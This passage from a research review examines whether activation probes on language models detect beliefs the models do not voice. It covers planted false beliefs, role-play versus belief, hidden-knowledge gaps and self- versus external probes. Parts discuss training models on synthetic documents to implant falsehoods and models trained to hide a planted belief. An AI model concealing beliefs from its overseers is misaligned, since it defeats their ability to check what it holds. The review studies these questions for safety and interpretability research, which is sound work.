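The measures in *Believe It or Not* are only partly independent. Prompted models did well on the ordinary probe and on related tasks but poorly under pressure, which suggests that the measures differ in what they detect. But a claim's plausibility affects nearly all of them. For most measures, the probability the original model gave the false answer explained around 60% of the variation in how well the planting worked. Two tests could therefore agree about Kansas and gravity merely because one claim is plausible and the other isn't.

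A stricter check is whether two measures agree about individual facts within one model. Sutradhar and Roger compared the count of falsity words with how often a model still asserted a fact after two challenges. Across models, the measures agreed. The original model had the highest count and still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, while the trained models had low counts and still asserted it in about half. Within the model trained only on documents, however, the two measures were unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03 over 80 facts). After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, in the expected direction. So even when the measures agree across models, that doesn't guarantee that an internal measure can be used to identify which claims a model believes.

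The regress is more serious if a model has learned to hide the planted belief, because its answers then can't confirm that it has the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect more than the model's statements about them. For example, researchers can train a model to believe that the user is a woman but never to say so, and then check whether its advice changes. A probe that detected the belief in such a model would be more useful than one that only matched the model's answers.

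### Acting a part

A model might pass every test because it is playing a character who believes the claim. Agreement among the tests doesn't make this less likely if a model playing that character would pass each test as often as a model that believes the claim, because each positive result then leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged.

The tests therefore need to include situations in which a model that is pretending to believe a claim would behave differently from one that believes it. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a planted claim was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In situations where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model often dropped the subtle claims and those about recent events, while the models trained on documents were much more likely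 to keep them.

The training experiments by Slocum and colleagues support the same conclusion. They put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened only the egregious claims. When they instead trained models on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, the models did not take up the claims at all. The researchers suggest that the model then learns the claim as part of a role, which it drops when the instruction is gone. If models learned claims from ordinary synthetic documents in the same way, they should have dropped those claims just as easily in normal conversation, but they did not.

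This is good evidence against acting that depends on an instruction in the prompt. It is weaker evidence against a role that training has made permanent, because the model would then have no instruction to drop. Acting seems a more likely explanation for some claims than for others. The model that used the false law of gravity later identified it as false, much as an actor would, while the model with the Kansas result couldn't find the error even when the researchers told it there was one.

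Smith and colleagues found a similar contrast with prompts. Telling a model that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it drop a fictional character. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get any other answer from Gemini, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. If a planted claim survives every attempt to dislodge it and guides the model even when the stakes are high, calling it a performance no longer helps us predict anything, and on Smith and colleagues' view the model believes the claim. Someone who thinks that belief also requires a particular kind of internal state could still disagree, and might point to the "what if" features in the adversarial probe.

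## Experiments comparing probes with the model's own answers

Planting a false belief in a model takes a training run and a long series of checks. Most studies instead compare a probe's accuracy on ordinary questions with that of the model's own answers. When the probe is more accurate, researchers often conclude that the model knows more than its answers show.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reported a 40% difference between the accuracy of probes on LLaMA-7B and the accuracy of the model's own answers on TruthfulQA. The best single probe was 83.3% accurate, while 31.6% of the model's answers were truthful. These figures aren't directly comparable because the model had to write its own answers, whereas the probe judged one answer at a time as true or false, where guessing would have scored 50%.

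Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, made a closer comparison by sampling 30 answers to each question and using a probe to select one. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. But they compared the probe with the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote, not with a choice based on the model's output probabilities. In other experiments in the study, probes applied to a dataset they weren't trained on rarely beat a score computed from the output alone. A fair test needs to score the same answers with both the probe and the model's output probabilities.

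### Ranking answers by internal and external scores

Gekhman and colleagues designed their definition of knowledge for this comparison. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, let $W$ be a set of plausible wrong ones, and let $S$ be any method that uses the model to score an answer. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

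$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,c) > S(q,w)\right].$$

This is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

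| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Lowest of all | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | Near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

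For P(True), the researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability it gives to "correct" as the score. "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" on this score, which doesn't count as the right order. The probe puts all eight pairs in the right order, so its scores give a $K$ of 1, meaning perfect knowledge of the answer.

However, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would classify every answer in the table as incorrect, including the two correct ones. A perfect $K$ means only that the right answers scored higher than the wrong ones. That is much weaker than taking it to be true that Volvo makes the B58, since a person who had never heard of the bus might also rank Volvo above Stellantis.

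### Right answers that the model never produced

Gekhman and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions each on who makes a product, who wrote a book, whom someone is married to, or which record label represents a musician. For each question they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and another model marked each one as correct or incorrect. In 64% of cases the sampled answers didn't include the dataset's answer, so the researchers added it.

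The probe gave a higher average $K$ than any of three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it accounts for much of the difference between Llama and the other models. The gap therefore depends on how researchers question the model. The definition compares the probe with every possible external score, but a study can only test a few.

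On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, on 9% of questions the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any sample. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that the model had less than a 1% chance of generating the right answer.

The probe learned from labels of correctness, so it might have worked out some answers that the model hadn't. Gekhman and colleagues trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, using the model's default answer as the correct example and an unusual sampled answer as the wrong one, so the labels probably matched the model's beliefs. This also creates a case of aliasing, because every correct example was also the model's preferred answer. But the probe ranked first an answer that the model practically never gives, which it would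 not have done if it had learned only to recognise preferred answers.

The probe could also have learned in part to rank names higher when they are worded as they are in the dataset, and this is harder to exclude. The correct examples in training matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes odd wording more common. When the researchers add a missing answer, it is the only candidate that didn't come from the model. They could check for this cue by also adding the right answer to a different question, such as another bus manufacturer from the same dataset. If the probe often ranked that name first too, the 9% would be less impressive.

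The probe was also less useful for choosing among answers the model produced. Picking the sample with the highest probe score gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the sample with the highest output probability and 21.2% for the default answer. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answers missing from the samples. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$, but without the added answers its accuracy rose by only one point.

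### A verdict on the wrong side of the cut-off

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of such a gap requires access to activations. Their main example is Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. They used 600 arguments built from 30 logical structures, and paired each valid conclusion with one made invalid by a single change. They trained probes on 29 structures and tested them on the one left out.

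The comparison they recommend uses the output margin,

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}},$$

where $z$ is the score the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. This margin needs no training and no access to earlier layers, yet its AUROC was 0.887, against 0.964 for the probes. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever $m$ is above 0, and here every margin was.

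Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one has 2.5. The model accepts both, although it ranks them correctly. If it answered YES only when $m$ was above 2.93, it would get both right. Villuri and colleagues found roughly this cut-off when they fitted it on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, which raised accuracy to 81%. They got the same result without fitting by using the median margin as the cut-off, which only requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

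A simple calculation shows that 81% is about as much as any cut-off could achieve. Suppose the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Villuri and colleagues measured a separation of 1.72, which gives an AUROC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 80.5%. The probe was 89.8% accurate. So the misplaced cut-off accounts for about 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model and the probe, and the other nine need a different explanation.

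The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model and wording, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0 (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking changed much less. Adding four worked examples to the small model's prompt moved its average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above 0 to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. This matches the probe's accuracy, but reasoning may produce a verdict that the model didn't have before.

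In larger models, the gap between probe and margin almost disappeared. The probe and margin AUROCs were 0.989 and 0.979 for the model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.989 and 0.980 for the one with 8 billion. The 4-billion model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and the probe was right about 52 of those. But the probe's accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was also wrong about some 30 questions that the model got right, so the two disagreed on about 82 questions in total. If the model had a belief in every case, the bound on misread beliefs from an earlier section implies that each disagreement involves either a belief the probe misread or one the model misreported.

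### Three regimes and a maze

Comparing the probe with the margin can distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Does moving the cut-off help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Yes |
| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | No |
| Absence | Low | Low | No |

"Concealment" means that the activations encode a verdict that the final step, from activations to answer, does not use. It doesn't imply an intention to hide anything.

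One weakness of the logic questions is that an invalid conclusion can look implausible by itself. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, down from 0.962. The AUROC fell further, from 0.915 to 0.592, for conclusions changed only by swapping the roles of two things in the sentence. So the probe detects some information about logical validity, but much of its overall score comes from the conclusion alone.

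They therefore built a second task in which the conclusion alone gives no clue to whether it is right. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position is the true end point of some other ant's path with the same number of moves, so right and wrong positions look alike. A probe given only the stated position scored 0.500.

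Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. Both are close to chance, and the small gap between them shows that the method doesn't always produce a large one. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704.

The explanation that worked for the logic questions doesn't fit the short paths. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.587 for the margin limits accuracy to about 56% at any cut-off. Most of the information the probe found never reached the margin. The model may have worked out where some ants ended up and failed to use that result, or its activations may have held evidence, such as the separate moves, but no conclusion about where the ant ended up.

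### Four explanations and how to test them

A probe could outperform a model's answers for at least four reasons. Each one suggests a different way to close the gap.

| Explanation | What should close the gap |
|---|---|
| The model has a true belief that its answer doesn't express | Asking in a way that lets the model use the belief |
| The model's cut-off is in the wrong place | Moving the cut-off |
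| The probe reads surface cues in the answer | Giving the same cues to a classifier that has no access to activations |
| The probe learned the task from its labels | Giving the model the same labels |

More than one of these can be true of the same gap, as the logic questions show.

### Cues in the text of the answer

Surface cues are most likely to matter when models write their own answers. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. When they marked answers by matching keywords, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two capable language models marked the answers more strictly, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the probes 0.818. The models often failed by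 writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without knowing any logic.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in choosing among sampled answers. On 39 questions that had both right and wrong samples, a probe picked a right answer 34 times. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer had a final line did so 35 times. On 26 of the 39 questions, every sample with a readable answer was right, so a selector only had to avoid the samples without one.

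A probe may also measure something about the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had processed a question but before it had written anything. The probes could predict whether the coming answer would be right, and "I don't know" replies also tended to come with distinctive probe scores. These probes probably measure how confident the model is or how easy the question is, since they can't measure the truth of an answer that doesn't exist yet.

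The two main studies are fairly well protected against this. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't affect the ranking. Villuri and colleagues pair each valid conclusion with an invalid one from the same premises. Their ten text features are also less of a concern for *Inside-Out*, where most answers are short names, although this doesn't rule out the cue that comes from the dataset's wording.

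### Labels that teach the probe the task

Probes are usually trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model is given a question and perhaps a few examples. Liu and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by training all of GPT2-XL on true answers and comparing it with a probe on the original model. The probe was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on BoolQ, but the retrained model was more accurate by 6.9 points on science questions and by 4.0 on a set of factual claims called CREAK. The original model's answers on CREAK were only 51.1% accurate, so comparing the probe with the original model alone would have shown a large gap in the probe's favour.

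This makes a gap between a trained probe and an untrained model weak evidence that the model has beliefs it doesn't express. The probe might have learned how to interpret the questions, such as what counts as "true" in an ambiguous claim. The original model may still have had hidden information that the training taught it to use.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that the gap in accuracy between probes and the model's own choices varied with the type of question. On TruthfulQA, their probes were 21.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B's choices and 19.6 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B's. On science and technology exam questions, both differences were 0.2 points. If the gaps came from a general inability to express beliefs, we would expect a larger gap on exam questions. Right answers on TruthfulQA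 have a particular style, often denying a popular claim, and a probe can learn that style from labels.

A test of social bias in the same study gives clearer evidence of this. On about half of its questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama chose this option 13% to 27% of the time, depending on the version of the test, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The probes could have learned from the labels how common that answer was. Moving the model's cut-off toward the same option might also have narrowed the gap, so this case may combine two of the explanations.

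Park and colleagues propose that a model represents the right answer and its own choice along different directions, which diverge in later layers. Their intervention to align the two improved accuracy. Villuri and colleagues found the directions well aligned on their YES/NO questions. The answer format may partly explain the difference. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion model's margin had an AUROC as low as 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards, which changing the cut-off cannot fix. Multiple-choice questions usually depend on such letters, so a misplaced cut-off is less likely to explain the whole gap on those questions.

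### Answers that other prompts bring out

Some evidence for unexpressed knowledge doesn't use probes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text that comes before it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when asked to answer questions without reasoning first. The standard for recall was demanding, since a model had to do well on four versions of the question, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

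Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe. The difference between P(True) and the probability of generating an answer fits this suggestion. For example, Gemma had almost no chance of generating "Volvo Buses" as an answer, but its P(True) for that answer was 0.980.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint. They gave 16 models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. But the hint is informative, since someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris.

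To control for this, they paired questions of the same type and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of the other's. They compared cases where the model had rated the two openings about equally likely. The four models in this test continued the right opening more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. So the models had some information about the right answer beyond the hint.

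But when Sok and colleagues tried many possible openings in Llama-3.1 8B without using the right answer, the model usually continued its own wrong opening more confidently than the right one. This result counts against describing these errors as true beliefs the model can't express. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue rejects the wrong names that come to mind, whereas Llama seems to favour the wrong answer even though it still contains some information that supports the right one.

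### Why the two main results are hard to compare

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output scores. Their results support this for the logic questions, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. Adding the same number $t$ to every score leaves each comparison in the formula for $K$ unchanged:

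$$S(q,c) + t > S(q,w) + t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S(q,c) > S(q,w).$$

A model that rated every proposed answer as true could still have a $K$ of 1 by its P(True) scores, as long as it scored the correct answers slightly higher than the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore ruled out a bias toward approval as an explanation before Villuri and colleagues proposed it.

The closest comparison in each study is between the probe and the best external score. For Qwen3-8B on logic, the probe's AUROC is about 1% higher in relative terms than the margin's. For Llama-3-8B on facts, the gap in $K$ is 14%. Differences between the tasks could easily explain why the gaps differ. The logic prompts contain everything the model needs, and the answer is one of two words. In *Inside-Out*, the model has to retrieve an obscure name from its weights, and the comparison includes names it would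 almost never produce. The logic arguments are synthetic, and no model in either study has more than 9 billion parameters, so neither result is much evidence about the largest models.

The wording of P(True) might also have widened the gap in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues asked models to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and arbitrary letters like these sometimes spoiled the ranking for Villuri and colleagues. P(True) still beat the other external scores, so it clearly wasn't reversed, but asking for YES or NO might have made it stronger. Researchers could rerun the comparison with several wordings and fit the best combination of output scores on the same 2,000 questions that trained the probe. If a large gap remained, neither the wording nor the training labels would be likely to explain it.

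Even then, the gap could consist of information that the model doesn't treat as true. Suppose a model never names a certain writer's husband correctly, but a probe ranks his name first. A researcher could ask the model what the writer's husband does for a living, without naming him. If the model gives the right man's profession, it probably has a true belief about the marriage that it fails to express when asked for the name. If it gives the profession of the man it wrongly names, it is reasoning from a false belief, and the probe has found information that the model doesn't treat as true.

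## Experiments comparing one model's probe with another's

A probe might predict which questions a model will get wrong only because some questions are hard for every model. To check this, researchers train a second probe to predict the same model's results from a different model's activations. If the second probe does just as well, the signal in the first model's activations may not be specific to that model.

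This is a test for privileged access, a term from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without watching your behaviour, while other people need outside evidence. A model's activations would be privileged in this sense if they carried information about the model that no other model's activations did.

### Whether a statement is true and whether an answer will be right

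Suppose we ask two models for the capital of Australia. Model A answers Canberra and model B answers Sydney. The statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has the label "true" for both models, but a label for whether the model's own answer is right would be "right" for A and "wrong" for B.

Truth probes could tell us something about belief if the two models believe different things. Suppose we have good behavioural evidence that B really believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and we train a truth probe on each model. If the probes detect truth, both would classify the statement about Canberra as true, whereas if they read belief, they would give opposite outputs. On statements that both models believe, equally good probes are no evidence against belief, since two models can believe the same fact.

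A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly reveals less about what the model believes. Even a perfect one would output only "wrong" for B, whether B believes the capital is Sydney or has no view and is about to guess. Similarly, "right" could mean that A has a true belief or is about to make a lucky guess. Such a probe could still help to show whether a model has anything to base an answer on. The studies in this section mostly use probes of this kind.

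### Self-probes and external probes

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded which questions each model answered correctly, then trained linear probes to predict this from activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A self-probe reads the activations of the model whose success it predicts. An external probe reads those of another model, either one of the other two or an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search.

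On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage over external probes. External probes matched them for all three models on mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. Gemma's self-probe was ahead on factual questions by about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best source for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

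### How agreement between models hides a difference

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these results were misleading because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. An external probe can therefore do well by predicting whether the model it reads will succeed.

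Suppose models A and B each get 500 of 1,000 questions right. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, and only one is right on 200. An external probe detects perfectly whether B will succeed but has no other information about A. A self-probe detects whether A will succeed, but is wrong on 20% of the questions in each of these three groups. The table shows how often each probe is right about A.

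| Questions | Number | Self-probe | External probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both right or both wrong | 800 | 640 | 800 |
| Only one of them right | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

Both probes have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.8 on the full set, although only the self-probe uses any information about A. On the 200 disagreements, the self-probe's AUROC is still 0.8, but the external probe's is 0.

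Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested their probes on only the questions where the two models' results differed. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to detect whether B succeeded and predict the opposite. The self-probes now had an advantage on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they still had none on mathematics. Probes with a hidden layer, which can learn nonlinear patterns, gave the same results.

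The advantage on facts first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this reflects each model retrieving the facts it happens to have memorised, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which is the same for every model.

### The size of the advantage

The reported advantage on facts is about 5%, but this is not a difference of five percentage points. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

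$$\frac{A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{external}}}{1 - A_{\text{external}}},$$

where each $A$ is an AUROC. In a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the self-probe for Gemma on TriviaQA was ahead by 0.034, which was 6.8% of the remaining distance. The external probe's AUROC must therefore have been about 0.50 and the self-probe's about 0.53. The same calculation for all nine factual combinations gives self-probes an AUROC of between about 0.50 and 0.57, averaged over layers. Even at the best layer, the range is only about 0.53 to 0.59. The activations carry some information about which of two models will be right, but not much.

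The advantage may also come partly from the external probes doing worse than chance. In the example above, a self-probe with random outputs would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the disagreements and would still easily beat the external probe. In the experiments, the external probes rarely fell much below 0.5, so this effect is probably limited. But for Llama on TriviaQA and Gemma on HotpotQA, the figures imply that the self-probe was at about 0.5 and the external probe slightly below it. Those two results are weak evidence that the self-probe detected anything about its own model. They could instead mean that the external probe detected information private to the other model.

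Ashuach and colleagues considered whether the disagreements were just harder questions. They argue that difficulty should have weakened both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lost more. But we would expect this if the external probes had relied on the other model's success, so their larger loss doesn't show that the self-probes had found something.

Errors in marking the answers are another concern, and they matter more on disagreements than on the full set. The researchers counted a factual answer as right if it contained any accepted form of the correct answer, while the mathematics problems had official marking scripts. Suppose two models really agree on 850 of 1,000 questions, and the marking is wrong for 3% of each model's answers. About 50 agreements would then look like disagreements, making up about a quarter of the disagreement set. Random errors would only weaken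 both probes. But if the marking depends on how a model words its answers, that model's activations might predict the wording and give the self-probe an unearned advantage. Villuri and colleagues found that rough marking rules can create a probe signal that persists even in tests for transfer.

### Studies that found little private information

*Masked by Consensus* responds to several studies that had cast doubt on privileged information. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) used whole language models instead of probes, training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the input included the answer being judged, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Qwen gets more of the questions right itself, so it can check the answer against its own, which makes the experiment closer to a test of telling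 right answers from wrong ones than a test of self-knowledge.

When the predictors saw only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. These figures are not very informative. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that Llama will succeed would be about as accurate.

A stronger result is that Qwen3-8B predicted its own success better after training on the records of eight models (AUROC 0.867) than after training only on its own record (0.835). It had eight times as much training data, but most of that data was about other models, so much of what helps to predict success must be common to them. These results don't rule out a small private signal, because Xiao and colleagues tested on all the questions, not only on disagreements.

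Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a model's success could be predicted from the question alone. They used a sentence-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters, which can recognise a question's topic but stores few facts. A classifier using its vectors predicted LLaMA-3-8B's success on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.826. A probe on LLaMA's own activations reached 0.888, so most of the probe's success could have come from the question. For instance, if a model is good at science and poor at history, a question's topic helps predict whether the model will answer correctly.

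When Seo and colleagues tested on topics that were not in the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.576 for the small model's vectors and 0.703 for LLaMA's activations, and the gap between them widened from 0.06 to 0.13. This is evidence that LLaMA's activations contain some information beyond the question's topic, although part of the gap may exist because a larger model represents any question in more detail. An external probe on a model of similar size, as in *Masked by Consensus*, controls for that better.

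Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, avoided the problem of misled external probes by comparing each model's score for itself. Their models draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. For items that one model got right and another got wrong, they checked whether the model that erred had the higher error score. A signal common to both models would identify the model that erred half the time. A linear probe trained on correctness labels identified it in 56.5% of cases, and the best method in 63.4%. As with the factual questions, the scores seem to contain a little information about the particular model, though Cui and colleagues don't regard it as knowledge private to the model.

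### Errors that look like correct answers

Cheang and colleagues raise a different doubt, because errors based on a strong association, such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace, look much like correct answers inside the model. At layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, they measured the cosine similarity between activations for different prompts, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was about 0.2 both for correct answers and for errors based on associations. It was about 0.5 for other errors, because their activations depended less on the person named.

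Some of the resemblance comes from the sorting method, because Cheang and colleagues had sorted the errors by blocking attention from the person's name. But corrupting the activations for the name or for the last token also affected correct answers and errors based on associations in similar ways, and they hadn't used those interventions to sort the errors.

The resemblance makes errors harder to detect, but a sincere false belief should resemble a true one. Someone who believes that Obama was born in Chicago is in the same kind of state as someone who believes he was born in Honolulu, and can't discover the error by introspection. If false beliefs were always marked internally as false, we would wonder why anyone accepted them.

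Another of their experiments fits this reading. They trained LLaMA to decline questions it had answered wrongly and still answer those it had got right. After training on errors without a strong association, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After training on errors based on associations, it declined only 33%. A person would have the same difficulty learning to say "I don't know" only about their false beliefs.

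However, a strong association isn't necessarily a belief. The name "Obama" may lead a model to answer "Chicago" when it would answer "Honolulu" to a differently worded question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes such slips from errors that persist however the model is questioned. Persistence isn't enough either, since the study suggests that persistent errors arise because the model has no usable memory and makes up an answer. The best candidates for false beliefs are errors that persist and also draw on a strong association. If the activations for these errors still resembled those for correct answers, and the model also reasoned from the errors, the case for belief would be fairly strong.

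These results also suggest that the self-probes in *Masked by Consensus* may have detected missing memories. If B remembers some obscure person and A doesn't, A's activations could show that A recalled nothing relevant. Ashuach and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced each question with a list of the names and nouns in it. Probes on these lists kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance on the factual datasets, so familiarity with the things mentioned accounts for much of the signal. Researchers could test the missing-memory explanation by sorting the disagreements by type of error. It would be supported if the self-probe's advantage disappeared for errors based on strong associations. If the advantage remained, the model's activations would contain evidence against answers that it seems to accept.

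### Before and after the answer

Because the probes read only the question, they may miss information that a model produces while answering. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) found such a difference for kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts. Before three models answered, probes on their own activations revealed no more about their particular weaknesses than probes on other models' activations did, though the probes had little training data. After models had answered five questions of each kind, the probability they gave to their answers did reflect their particular weaknesses. The partial correlation, which removes the difficulty common to all models, averaged 0.26 across 26 models and was positive for 23 of them.

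A belief should affect what a model does, but even private information in the activations may not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how their own answers would change if the prompt were different. Neither model predicted its own changes better than the other model did after training on the same data. A review of such work, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

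Researchers could get closer to belief by training probes to predict which answer each model will give, rather than whether the answer will be right. If A is about to name Sydney as Australia's capital and B is about to name Melbourne, a perfect predictor of success gives "wrong" for both. They could test these probes on questions that the models get wrong in different ways. If A's activations predicted "Sydney" better than B's did, the probe would have found something particular to A and specific enough to be the content of a belief. It might still be only the word that A was about to write, so researchers would also need to check whether A relied on the same answer when, for example, asked which city Australia's parliament meets in.
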